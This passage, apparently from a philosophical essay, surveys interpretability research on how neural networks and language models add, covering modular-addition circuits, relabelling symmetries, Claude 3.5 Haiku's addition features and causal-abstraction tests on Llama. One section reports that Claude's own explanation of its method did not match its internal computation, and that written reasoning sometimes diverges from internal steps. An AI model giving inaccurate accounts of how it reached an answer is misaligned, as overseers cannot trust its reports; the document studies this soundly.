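The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores across all possible inputs and answers. Most neurons also fit the account. For 433 of the 512, a single frequency explains over 85% of the variation in activation. But a good fit can be misleading, as it was for the games chip's "brightness" transistors, so Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network. They measured the effects using the network's loss, a penalty that falls as the network gives more probability to the right answers.

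Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply. Keeping only those five lowered it by 70%, so the rest was slightly harmful. The researchers also kept only the ten patterns of neuron activity that carry the sines and cosines for the five frequencies, which halved the loss. When they removed only those ten patterns, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability. These results are much stronger evidence than anything available for the addition cells in the human brain, because they show that the network uses the features and needs little else.

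Nanda and colleagues used the same measurements to follow the network through training. The circles formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on new sums was still low. Accuracy on new sums jumped afterwards, as the memorized answers faded. The cause seems to be weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training. Without it or something similar, the network never got past memorizing. The circles solve the task with smaller weights than a memorized list needs. So for this network, addition is simpler than its quus-like rival in a measurable sense, which is the sort of difference Lewis needed. But this difference depends on the network's design and training, so it doesn't show that addition is simpler in itself.

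The identities require multiplying coordinates, but an artificial neuron doesn't multiply its inputs by one another. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues showed what the layer of neurons produces but not how it does so. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for a simpler network without attention. Each neuron in that network follows one frequency and gives a noisy signal about the answer. The neurons that share a frequency are spread evenly around its circle, so their errors cancel, much as a majority vote can be right when many voters are unreliable. During training, one of several frequencies comes to dominate each neuron, and the random starting weights determine which one.

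The frequencies are therefore largely accidental. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) describes three networks that learned addition modulo 53 from different random starts. An automated method found rotations in all three, although such networks may use different circles or a different number of them. The method doesn't require anyone to guess the mechanism in advance, whereas nobody found the adder in the games chip without knowing to look for one. But someone still had to recognize that those rotations are what modular addition needs.

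### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called Nanda's mechanism the clock and described another way of adding with the same circles, the pizza. A pizza network finds the midpoint between two numbers instead of adding their angles. On a twelve-hour dial, 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 both make 6, and the midpoints of both pairs lie on the line from the centre to 3. The pair 8 and 10 also makes 6, since 18 − 12 = 6, and its midpoint lies on the same line on the other side of the centre, towards 9. Every sum has its own line through the centre, so the network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint, which means working out which pair of opposite pizza slices the midpoint is in. The neurons can treat opposite slices alike by taking an absolute value, so they don't have to multiply anything.

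The pizza method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On the dial, 12 + 6 makes 6 and 1 + 7 makes 8, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, where all the slices meet, so the midpoint can't distinguish the two sums. In the formula for the scores, every term is multiplied by |cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)|, where *p* is the modulus, and this factor shrinks to zero as the two numbers approach opposite points. Using several circles helps because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%. A clock network with three circles got every sum right.

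Zhong and colleagues trained their networks on addition modulo 59 and used two measurements to tell the mechanisms apart. "Gradient symmetricity" compares how a score responds to a small change in the first number's embedding and to the same change in the second's. The two responses match in a pizza, because only the midpoint matters, but generally differ in a clock, because the network multiplies the coordinates of one number by those of the other. "Distance irrelevance" runs from 0 to 1 and is low if the right answer's score depends on how far apart the two numbers are.

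| | Typical pizza network | Typical clock network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The clock network had ordinary attention, while in the pizza network the researchers had fixed the attention so that it always treated both numbers equally. When they mixed the two kinds, networks changed from pizza to clock fairly abruptly as the share of ordinary attention rose. Some networks may combine the two methods, and about two-thirds of the one-layer networks didn't arrange the numbers in clear circles. So even a complete list of a network's answers doesn't determine how it adds.

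### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are both versions of a more abstract algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which can replace one large modulus with several smaller ones. For example, 91 is 7 × 13, and the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. A machine could therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13, then finding the one number that fits both results.

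This doesn't work exactly for 113, which is prime, but the circles do something similar. At frequency 14, a neuron that responds strongly when the answer is 37 also responds when it is 29 or 45, and somewhat less at 21 or 53. At another frequency, 37 has different neighbours. Each circle narrows the answer to a group of numbers, and only the right answer is near the middle of every group. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed for the right answer to stand out clearly grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found this pattern in trained networks of both types. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that divide 66, as the theorem suggests.

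Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) went further in a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, and denied that the clock arises naturally. They downloaded the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published and found that the inputs to its neurons form the same disc of midpoints as in the pizza. They found the same similarity after training 703 networks of each type. The exception was a type of network that receives the two numbers side by side and keeps their circles separate. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) also tested networks with side-by-side inputs, and its checks ruled out the pizza in those networks.

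Part of this dispute is the factual question of whether the neurons in the published network receive midpoints. The follow-up gives good evidence that they do, but Zhong and colleagues measured very different values for their two networks, so the networks can't be alike in every respect. The rest of the dispute is about how much detail an algorithm should include. Marr's middle level doesn't settle this, because one can describe the same network as finding midpoints or, more abstractly, as narrowing down the answer on several circles.

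Each description predicts something that the others leave out. "It adds modulo 113" predicts the answers. The pizza description predicts which pairs of numbers will be hard for the network, and the more abstract algorithm predicts how many circles a network will need for a larger modulus. Some differences between networks appear only at an even lower level. Sager and colleagues changed the training rule so that the same periodic computation used nearly all of the 256 neurons in a layer, instead of the equivalent of about 154. The networks that used more neurons performed better when the researchers deleted some of their neurons, while the others learned subtraction about twice as fast. There seems to be no good reason to choose one of these levels as what the network *really* does.

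### The 112 relabellings

None of the descriptions at a lower level than "it adds" requires the tokens to stand for numbers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) summarizes the mechanism as mapping inputs onto rotations and composing them. That summary would be just as accurate if the tokens named 113 positions on a wheel.

Suppose someone doubles every label modulo 113. The token for 100 now stands for 87, the token for 50 stands for 100, and the token for 37 stands for 74. The network's answer is still right, because 87 + 100 = 187 and 187 − 113 = 74. Multiplying every label by any other nonzero number *m* also works, since *ma* + *mb* = *m*(*a* + *b*). The frequencies change too. After doubling, the circle that had frequency 14 has frequency 7, although no weight has changed. McCracken and colleagues use relabellings of this kind to compare neurons that have different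 frequencies.

There are 112 such relabellings, counting the one that changes nothing. Zero has to keep its label, because it is the only number that gives itself when added to itself. The new label for 1 can be any of the 112 nonzero numbers, and it determines all the other labels, since 2 is 1 + 1, 3 is 2 + 1 and so on.

This assumes that a number has the same label as an input and as an output. Nanda's network stores inputs and outputs separately, so their labels can differ. We could add 1 to every input label and 2 to every output label, and all the sums would still be right. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2026) shows that this brings the total to 113 × 112 = 12,656 relabellings. The network behaves identically under all of them, like the four-bit adder with its labels swapped.

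Riemenschneider and Frank also tested whether this freedom affects what networks learn. They trained each network to add modulo 113 in two invented "languages" that had no tokens in common. Each network came to use nearly the same internal space for answers in both languages, and when the researchers removed the space they had found using one language, the network could no longer add in the other. But the individual numbers didn't match up between the languages. When the researchers gave a problem in one language and read the answer from the other language's tokens, the answer was right only 1.1% of the time, about the same as guessing.

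They then added a second task, picking the larger of two numbers. Only the original labelling preserves both tasks. Doubling the labels, for example, turns 100 and 50 into 87 and 100, which reverses their order. With both tasks, the states for matching numbers had an average similarity of 0.84, where 1 means the same direction, up from 0.015 with addition alone. Reading the answer from the other language's tokens still worked only 12.5% of the time. Relations among tokens can therefore narrow down what the tokens could stand for, and this can affect the states a network forms, though it doesn't guarantee a perfect match.

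Labels can also make the same mechanism easy or hard to find. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, trained a network with Nanda's design and settings to multiply modulo 113. Earlier studies of multiplication had reported a confusing mixture of all frequencies. Nguyen wrote each number from 1 to 112 as a power of 3 modulo 113 and used the exponent as its new label. For example, 9 is 3², 27 is 3³, and their product is 3⁵, which equals 17 modulo 113. So 9 × 27 = 17 becomes 2 + 3 = 5, and multiplication turns into addition modulo 112. Under these labels the network used only four main frequencies, and 496 of its 512 neurons each followed a single frequency, compared with none under the usual labels. About 80% of the networks that Nguyen trained from different random starts worked this way.

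Like the four-bit adder, Nanda's network can be read as a multiplier if its labels are powers. The token for *a* could stand for 4ᵃ modulo 227, which works because 4¹¹³ is 1 modulo 227.

The training data fit all 112 labellings, because doubling every label in the data gives another list of correct sums. But training does settle which token is the right answer to each problem. If the network answered 100 + 50 with the token for 38, it would be wrong under all 112. An adder on a workbench seemed to need either numbers or some other standard to count as faulty. Training gives this network such a standard without fixing which number each token stands for. The researchers' convention can fix that, but then the tokens' meaning comes from the researchers.

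A network's internal states can at least be independent of particular tokens. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a network on addition modulo 59, with some numbers given through variables, as in "*b* = 17, 14 + *b*". The network looked up the value of *b* and passed it to the same circuit that handled ordinary sums. The state reaching this circuit was nearly the same whether the problem contained *b* or 17. Stich's reply to Pylyshyn needed a common state of this kind. But the common state doesn't show which number it stands for, since the numbers can still be relabelled in 58 ways that preserve addition modulo 59.

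### Benacerraf and positions in a structure

Perhaps this is not a defect, because arithmetic itself may not be about particular objects. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued for this in 1965 with a story about two children who learn that numbers are sets. One learns that each number is the set of all smaller numbers, and the other that each number after zero is a set whose only member is the number before it. They agree about every sum but disagree about whether 3 is a member of 17. Arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either definition, so Benacerraf concluded that numbers are not sets, or objects of any other kind. On his view, any endless sequence with a first member and the right order can serve as the numbers, and being the number 3 just means having a certain position in such a sequence.

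On this view, it would be a mistake to ask whether a token stands for the real 37 or for something else with the same position. A network that has the whole structure of addition modulo 113 would have everything that this arithmetic is about. That supports saying that the network adds, but not that a particular token is 37. In the ordinary sequence of numbers, every position is different, since 0 is the only number with nothing before it, 1 comes straight after it, and so on. In addition modulo 113, only zero has a distinctive position, because the relabellings can exchange 37 with any other nonzero number.

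Benacerraf's argument also concerns what arithmetic is about, which is a separate question from what makes a physical state represent anything. A wheel with 113 teeth has the same structure, and most people wouldn't say that it represents numbers when it turns. Someone who thinks that representing a number requires a connection with counting will find little of that connection in this network. If one bag holds 100 coins and another holds 50, there are 150 coins, but the network's answer is 37. Researchers have also found Fourier features in large language models, but those models learn from text that uses numerals for order, prices and quantities as well as sums. Doubling every label would therefore make many sentences in that text false.

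## Claude adding 36 and 59, and the rival accounts of how language models add

Language models learn from text that contains sums, but most of it has nothing to do with arithmetic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Anthropic released this small commercial model in October 2024. The researchers worked at Anthropic, so they could examine and change the model's activations.

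A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute that imitates the neurons with 30 million artificial units called features, few of which are active at once. For each prompt, they drew a graph of which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the answer. Because the graph describes the substitute, it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, they changed the strength of features inside Claude and checked whether the answer changed as they had predicted from the graph.

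To see what a feature responds to, the researchers recorded its activity at the equals sign on 10,000 prompts, one for each pair of numbers from 0 to 99. They plotted the results on a square, with the first number along one side and the second along the other. A feature for one particular total appears as a diagonal line, and a feature for last digits appears as a regular grid of dots. These patterns are visible only because the numbers along the sides are in order. Shuffling the numbers would make the dots look random without changing anything in Claude.

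For 36 + 59, Claude estimates the size of the sum and works out its last digit at the same time:

```
near 36 + near 60      --->  sum near 92   ---+

+--->  95
ends in 6 + ends in 9  --->  sum ends in 5 ---+
```

The numbers ending in 5 closest to 92 are 95, which is 3 away, and 85, which is 7 away. Numbers with the same last digit are 10 apart, so any estimate less than 5 away from the true sum is enough to pick out the right answer. This method has no separate step for carrying the 1, because an estimate of the whole sum already includes it.

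The researchers call "ends in 6 + ends in 9" a lookup-table feature because it works like an entry in the addition table that children memorize. A feature for "the sum is 5" needs intermediate features like this because it can't be computed directly from the two numbers. A feature adds up its weighted inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. Suppose a feature took its input directly from the two numbers and was active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four weights, so their combined total is the same as for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. At least one of them must then be high enough to activate the feature too, though neither pair adds up to 5.

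Interventions suggest that the two paths are separate. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, Claude answered 98 instead of 95, so only the last digit changed. The 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the features for the final 9, Claude answered 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. Nobody can yet predict exactly what happens when one of the paths is disrupted.

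Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. Even then, they say, they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing, so a step missing from their graphs may still exist in Claude. The graphs also take the model's attention as given, so they don't explain how the model selects which earlier tokens to use.

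Another worry is that the tidy features come from the substitute, which the researchers designed to be easy to interpret. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoided this kind of substitute by tracing the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, a model with public weights. They repeated another part of the Claude study, in which the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to the state capital, Austin. Their method found 257 important neurons, and the 23 they picked for their meaningful descriptions fell into the same six groups as Claude's features. Picking neurons by their descriptions made a match more likely, but five of the six groups also passed a causal test, in which changing the neurons' activity changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the Texas neurons, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Addition is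 one of their further case studies, which they say support the same conclusions.

### The same feature in a journal citation

Lindsey and colleagues also found the "6 + 9" feature active in texts that don't look like arithmetic problems. One was a table of astronomical measurements, where earlier measurements had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the current one had started at minute 6, so Claude predicted that it would end at minute 45. In another, a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Claude had to predict the year. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1995 (1959 + 36). The graph for this citation combined five features from ordinary sums with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

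The researchers then replaced the "6 + 9" feature with one for "9 + 9", and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is better evidence than an error caused by damaging the feature would be, because we can calculate which wrong answer to expect. It also counts against the idea that Claude has only memorized strings such as "36 + 59 = 95", since a memorized string wouldn't help it predict the year in a citation.

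Egan imagined two copies of an adder, one in a shop till and one in a goods lift, but Claude has an actual feature that helps with minutes in one text and years in another. The feature makes the same contribution in both, so a description in terms of arithmetic fits it better than one about telescopes or journals. A mechanistic description can also leave out the arithmetic and say that certain earlier features activate this one, which raises the scores of tokens ending in "5". But nobody can yet list those earlier features for every kind of text. Lindsey and colleagues leave open how Claude recognizes that a citation calls for addition and how it identifies the numbers to add.

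An addition feature's effect can also depend on the rest of the problem. Given (4 + 5) × 3, Claude correctly answers 27. The features for 4 + 5 push it towards answering 9, but they also activate features that use the 9 in the multiplication. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, help determine which effect is stronger. Describing the 4 + 5 features as supplying the sum covers both effects, so it is more complete than describing them as making Claude answer 9.

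### Claude's explanation of its method

The researchers asked Claude how it got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. Their graph for this longer prompt contained the same features as before, with no sign of that procedure for the tens. They suggest that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums through training's adjustments to its weights. This process doesn't ensure that the explanation matches the method.

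The explanation was partly right. Claude did add the two numbers, and it used something like 6 + 9. It may also have done some form of carrying that the incomplete graph missed.

Even a perfect match would have been weak evidence, because Claude would probably have described the schoolbook method whatever it had done, since people usually explain sums that way. A system's testimony helps us choose between two descriptions only if it would have said something different had the other description been true. Claude's testimony doesn't meet that condition for the method it used, and may not meet it for the function it computed. A model that computed some quus-like function but was trained on the same textbooks would also say that it had added. Interventions are more useful because their results should differ depending on which description is true.

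Steps that a model writes *before* its answer can affect that answer, because each written digit becomes an input to what follows. A researcher can change one of those digits and see whether the answer changes. But Lindsey and colleagues found cases in which written reasoning didn't match the steps inside the model.

### Heuristics, helices and digits

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had already argued in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized answers. One neuron in Llama 3 8B is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, this neuron and many others each add a little to the score for 158. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough for most of the model's arithmetic.

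The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to at least one simple rule. When they switched off all the neurons for a rule, accuracy on the problems that rule covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and fell less on other problems. They acknowledge that they looked for rules that people would recognize, so their list may reflect human habits as well as how the model works.

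Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, first studied how models store numbers. They found Fourier features with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, like those in the small network that learned modular addition, and a straight line that tracks a number's size. They call the combination a helix. On the circle with period 10, 36 sits at 216° and 59 at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, or one and a half turns, which is the position of every number ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, the two angles add up to 342°, the position of 95.

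In GPT-J, an older open model, the researchers replaced the stored state for a number with the state that the helix formula gives. This raised the right answer's score by most of the amount that the real state did, while a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it much less. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order didn't work, so the order matters to the model's computation. However, the researchers couldn't find the step that turns the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum. They think it uses trigonometric identities, but they haven't confirmed this.

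Other researchers have found models that add digit by digit. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, showed that a one-layer network trained to add long numbers handled the digits in parallel streams. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked in full-sized language models for neurons whose activity depended on the units, tens or hundreds column. Llama 3 reads and writes a number such as 347 as a single token, so it has no obvious need to separate the digits. The researchers gave the model 347 + 231, which makes 578, but replaced the activations of its units neurons with those from 261 + 512, which makes 773. The model's answer changed to 573, which differs from the correct answer only in the units digit.

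The intervention was imprecise, though, and often failed. On average, about 60% of the neurons in each layer of Llama 3 8B belonged to one of the three groups. When the researchers swapped the model's units neurons, the probability of the original answer fell by 79 percentage points, but the probability of the intended answer rose by only 31. Almost 30 points went to answers that weren't any combination of digits from the two correct sums.

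In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) examined when information appears across the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B. Simple classifiers could identify the form of the problem by about layer 14, carries and the sum by layer 19, and each digit of the sum after about layer 28. The correct token most often first became the model's top prediction at layer 30. Like the decoders that Kutter and colleagues trained on human neurons, these classifiers show that an experimenter can extract the information but don't establish that the model uses it.

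Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied carrying in Qwen3-4B, which writes one digit at a time from the left. To get each digit right, it has to account for the carry from the columns to the right. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. Measured in hundreds, that is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives a carry of 1, so the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6. Wen and colleagues call 1.51 the carry potential, and propose that the model estimates it with some random error before rounding.

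If the proposal is right, mistakes should cluster where the potential is close to a whole number, since a small error there changes the carry. Wen and colleagues found this pattern, which fits the close-carry errors that other researchers found in larger models. They also pushed the model's final activations along a line from one carry to the next, and activations near a boundary switched to a different digit after a smaller push. But they haven't traced the neurons that calculate the potential.

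| Account | Models | Problems | Main test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate plus last digit (Lindsey and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Two numbers from 0 to 99, and other texts | Replace one feature | 1995 became 1998 |
| Bag of heuristics (Nikankin and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Two numbers, four operations | Keep only the selected parts | 96% of Llama 3 8B's performance remained |
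| Helix (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Two numbers from 0 to 99 | Replace a number's state with the formula's | Right answer's score rose by 7.21 in GPT-J, against 8.34 with the real state |
| Digit by digit (Baeumel and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B and 70B, OLMo 2 7B, Gemma 2 9B | Three-digit numbers, mostly without carries | Swap the units neurons | Intended answer in 51% of cases for Llama 3 8B, 24% for Llama 3 70B and 44% for OLMo 2 7B |
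| Layer by layer (Yan) | Mainly Llama 3 8B | Mostly sums with three-digit answers | Train classifiers on each layer | Carries readable almost perfectly by layer 19 |
| Carry potential (Wen and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B | Three ten-digit numbers | Compare errors with a predicted curve | Curve explained 80% of the variation in error rates |

All these models are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, which may add differently.

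### Which accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement between the heuristics and the helix is about the level of description. "The answer is even" is a rule with period 2, and "the answer ends in 5" is a rule with period 10, so a neuron that takes its input from the right circle will seem to follow one of these rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the most important neurons in GPT-J as sums of waves with periods like these, plus a straight line. Their formulas achieved about 75% of the real neurons' performance. Nikankin and colleagues also studied GPT-J, so the heuristics and the helix probably describe many of the same neurons, the first by the problems that activate them and the second by the shape in which the model stores numbers.

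The accounts still disagree about how the model produces the answer. In a bag of heuristics, many neurons separately promote particular answers, and the model need not represent the sum anywhere until their effects are combined. In the helix account, the middle layers of GPT-J produce a single state representing the sum, and later layers convert it into a token. Experiments on GPT-J support the existence of such a state, but the evidence is weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, and the two models may work differently.

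Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the heuristics are fragments of digit circuits. They found a neuron for even answers among the units neurons, and one for answers from 900 to 999 among the hundreds neurons. Both fit the suggestion, but they inspected only the strongest neurons, and only by eye. The neuron for answers between 150 and 180 fits less well, because it depends on both the hundreds and tens digits.

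Claude's estimate also spans more than one digit, which may be a real conflict with the digit account. In sums without carries, combining an estimate with a last digit gives the same answer as adding each column separately, so most of Baeumel and colleagues' experiments don't distinguish the two methods. One of their tests with carries does. They started with 347 + 231 = 578 and replaced the units neurons' activations with those from 347 + 415 = 762. If the model chose the number ending in 2 that was closest to its estimate, it should answer 582, which is 4 away from 578. If it handled each digit separately, it should answer 572. Across 200 swaps of this kind, answers that kept the original tens digit gained much more probability than answers that raised it by one. This favours separate digits in Llama 3 8B, at least over the simplest version of Claude's method. Claude may still combine an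 estimate with a last digit, since nobody has reported the same test on it.

In Yan's results, the sum becomes readable several layers before its separate digits do. This need not be another conflict, because the classifiers for the sum only had to choose among neighbouring totals, such as 500 to 509, which they could do from the last digit alone. The result therefore doesn't show that the model has a state for the whole sum before it has the digits.

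The carry potential and Claude's estimate look like the same quantity on different scales. For 36 + 59, the tens digits add up to 8 and the units contribute 1.5 tens, which makes 9.5 tens, or 95. An estimate of 92 is 9.2 tens, so it corresponds to a potential of 1.2 instead of 1.5. Both round down to 1, so the tens digit is 9 either way. But Claude can combine its estimate with a last digit, whereas Qwen has to produce the leading digits before the last one. Wen and colleagues also found that 0 and 9 are far apart in Qwen's final layer, although they would be neighbours on a circle with period 10. That doesn't refute the helix, which Kantamneni and Tegmark found in other models and in earlier layers.

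### Whether heuristics can add

Nikankin and colleagues contrast the bag of heuristics with a genuine algorithm, which they would expect to work on every problem. But a model with only heuristics can still meet Egan's condition for computing addition, if the heuristics work reliably. The condition is that the states for two numbers together cause the state for their sum, and it doesn't require any particular method.

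Claude adds by combining an estimate of the sum with its last digit. Finding the last digit takes at most 100 entries, one for each pair of digits, and the same entries work for 36 + 59 and for 1959 + 36. A child who adds on paper also relies on a memorized table of this size. A critic can object that a list of all 10,000 sums would meet the condition too, and that looking up an answer isn't adding. But Claude's method isn't such a list, because combining the estimate with the last digit replaces most of the entries a complete list would need.

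A method can be an algorithm even if each of its parts, taken alone, is only a heuristic. "Near 92" and "ends in 5" each fit many answers. But if the estimate is always less than 5 away from the true sum and the last digit is always right, combining them always gives the right answer. This is a short proof, like the one about cancelling carries in the electronic adder. Nobody has shown that Claude's estimates are always this accurate, so the proof applies to the method but not yet to Claude.

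Mistakes don't settle the question either. GPT-J got 80.5% of two-number sums right in Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests, and Llama 3.1 8B got 98%. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more relevant heuristic neurons on average, but those neurons gave slightly less support to the right answer. The model seemed to have rules for these problems, but they supported the right answer too weakly, which is closer to a weak signal in an adder than to a missing entry in a list. The difference in support was small, though, so this is only suggestive.

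In the small network that learned modular addition, a sudden jump in accuracy marked the change from memorizing to adding. Nikankin and colleagues found no such moment in Pythia-6.9B, which they examined from training step 23,000, when it first did arithmetic well, to step 143,000. Its heuristics developed gradually, and switching off 25 relevant neurons in each layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. If this model adds, it probably didn't start at an exact moment.

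Heuristics cover a smaller range of numbers than the electronic adder does. A single full adder with a memory for its carry can add numerals of any length, but a neuron for answers between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a ten-digit answer. To add numbers that long, Llama 3 would need to apply its heuristics to one group of digits at a time and pass carries between the groups. Unless it does, "adds numbers up to 1,000" describes it better than "adds". Ross would say that it only simulates addition even below 1,000, but he would say the same of the full adder, so his argument doesn't favor the adder over heuristics.

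## Llama's addition neurons and the test of causal abstraction

The rival accounts of how language models add differ on which intermediate results a model computes. Researchers can test an account by checking whether the algorithm it proposes is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that changing a state inside the network always has the effect that the matching change would have in the algorithm.

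*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates the test with a network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. Suppose the hypothesis is that it adds *x* and *y* first and then adds *z*. A researcher runs the network on 4, 8 and 5 and copies the state that supposedly stands for *x* + *y*. She then runs it on 1, 2 and 3, but partway through she overwrites the same state with the copy. If the hypothesis is right, the network now adds 12 to 3 and answers 15 instead of 6. Researchers call this kind of transplant an interchange intervention. Other hypotheses about the copied state predict other answers:

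| What the state stands for | Its value for 4, 8 and 5 | Predicted answer for 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | 12 | 12 + 3 = 15 |
| *x* + *z* | 9 | 9 + 2 = 11 |
| *y* + *z* | 13 | 13 + 1 = 14 |
| *x* + *y* + *z* | 17 | 17 |

If the state only correlates with *x* + *y* and later layers ignore it, the answer stays at 6. A decoder would not reveal that later layers ignore the state. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses transplants to test which of these sums each layer has computed in GPT-2 small, an early language model, after it was trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. One match could be luck, so researchers repeat the transplant with many pairs of inputs and report how often the network and the algorithm agree.

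Geiger and colleagues propose that this is what it takes for any physical system to implement an algorithm. There must be a rule that translates the system's states into the algorithm's, and a rule that matches interventions on one with interventions on the other, such that

translation of (the system after a change) = the algorithm after the matching change.

Without any intervention, this is Cummins's square, in which the causal route and the arithmetical route end at the same number. Causal abstraction also requires the two routes to agree after someone intervenes partway. The electronic adder passes this test. If an engineer forces the carry wire out of cell 2 low during 6 + 7, the output falls from 13 to 9, and omitting that carry on paper also gives 9.

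### Finding the state to transplant

In the adder, every step of the algorithm has its own wire, but a trained network usually spreads a number over many neurons, each of which also helps store other things. In Llama-3.1-8B, the state at one position in the text after each layer is a list of 4,096 values. Researchers therefore look for directions in this space of values and transplant only the part of the state that lies along them.

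Suppose two neurons have activations (1, 2) in one run and (5, 0) in another, and the direction of interest is (0.6, 0.8). The first state's value along that direction is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, and the second's is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3.0. To give the first state the second's value, we move it 0.8 units along the direction, to (1.48, 2.64). Its value at right angles to the direction stays the same. Several such directions together span a subspace.

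Nobody knows the right directions in advance, so *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a way to learn them, called distributed alignment search. A program performs transplants along a set of directions and compares the network's answers with those the algorithm predicts. It then adjusts the directions to make the predicted answers more likely, without changing the network. Researchers test the learned directions on pairs of inputs that the program has not used. The search is powerful, but it selects directions only for making the hypothesis come out true, which is the source of the main objection to it.

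### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (May 2026), Feucht, Haklay and colleagues reported using this search on Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model ordinary sums and questions about months, weekdays and the 24-hour clock, such as "What month is six months after August?"

Earlier researchers had found that Llama represents the months as positions on a circle, but the model's mistakes suggest that it doesn't answer by turning that circle, as the small network did with its own circles for addition modulo 113. With the months numbered from 1 to 12, Llama answered every question correctly when the numbers added up to 12 or less, but only 55% of those with a larger sum. A circle has no beginning or end, so turning it should be no harder when the answer falls in the next year.

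The search located the main step in the layer 18 neurons at the last position in the text. Just before these neurons, the researchers could transplant the starting month and the number of months separately. For instance, moving the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make Llama answer December, two months after October. On new pairs, Llama gave the predicted answer for 93.4% of transplants of the starting month and 97.5% of transplants of the number of months. Just after these neurons, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and the researchers could transplant the result instead. The circle of months didn't reliably appear at that position until layers 22 to 25, so Llama had apparently combined its inputs without it.

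Feucht and colleagues then tested whether the result was an ordinary sum by moving it between different kinds of question. When they copied the state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer February, which is the 14th month if one keeps counting past December. These transplants worked about as often as Llama normally answers such questions correctly. For weekdays and hours, they worked at least 40% of the time.

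They also copied the state in the opposite direction, from "six months after August" into an addition problem, where the predicted answer was 14. Across the months questions, more than 60% of these transplants produced the predicted sum, counting answers exactly 100 too high. None made Llama more likely to name a month. Questions whose answer was March led to 15 if the count had passed December and 3 if it hadn't, so the copied state couldn't have stood only for March.

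The same transplant shows where some of Llama's mistakes come from. For example, Llama gets "twenty months after October" wrong. October is the tenth month, so the sum is 30 and the answer is June. When the researchers moved states from questions Llama had got wrong into addition problems, Llama gave the correct sum in 63% of interventions. In many of these cases, Llama had evidently added correctly and then failed to turn the sum into a month.

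The answers that were 100 too high, such as 114 for 14, suggest a small correction to the claim that the state stands for 14. Sums in questions about months never reach 100, so the model may not need to store the hundreds digit. If so, the state specifies only that the number ends in 14, and the hundreds digit comes from the addition problem, sometimes wrongly.

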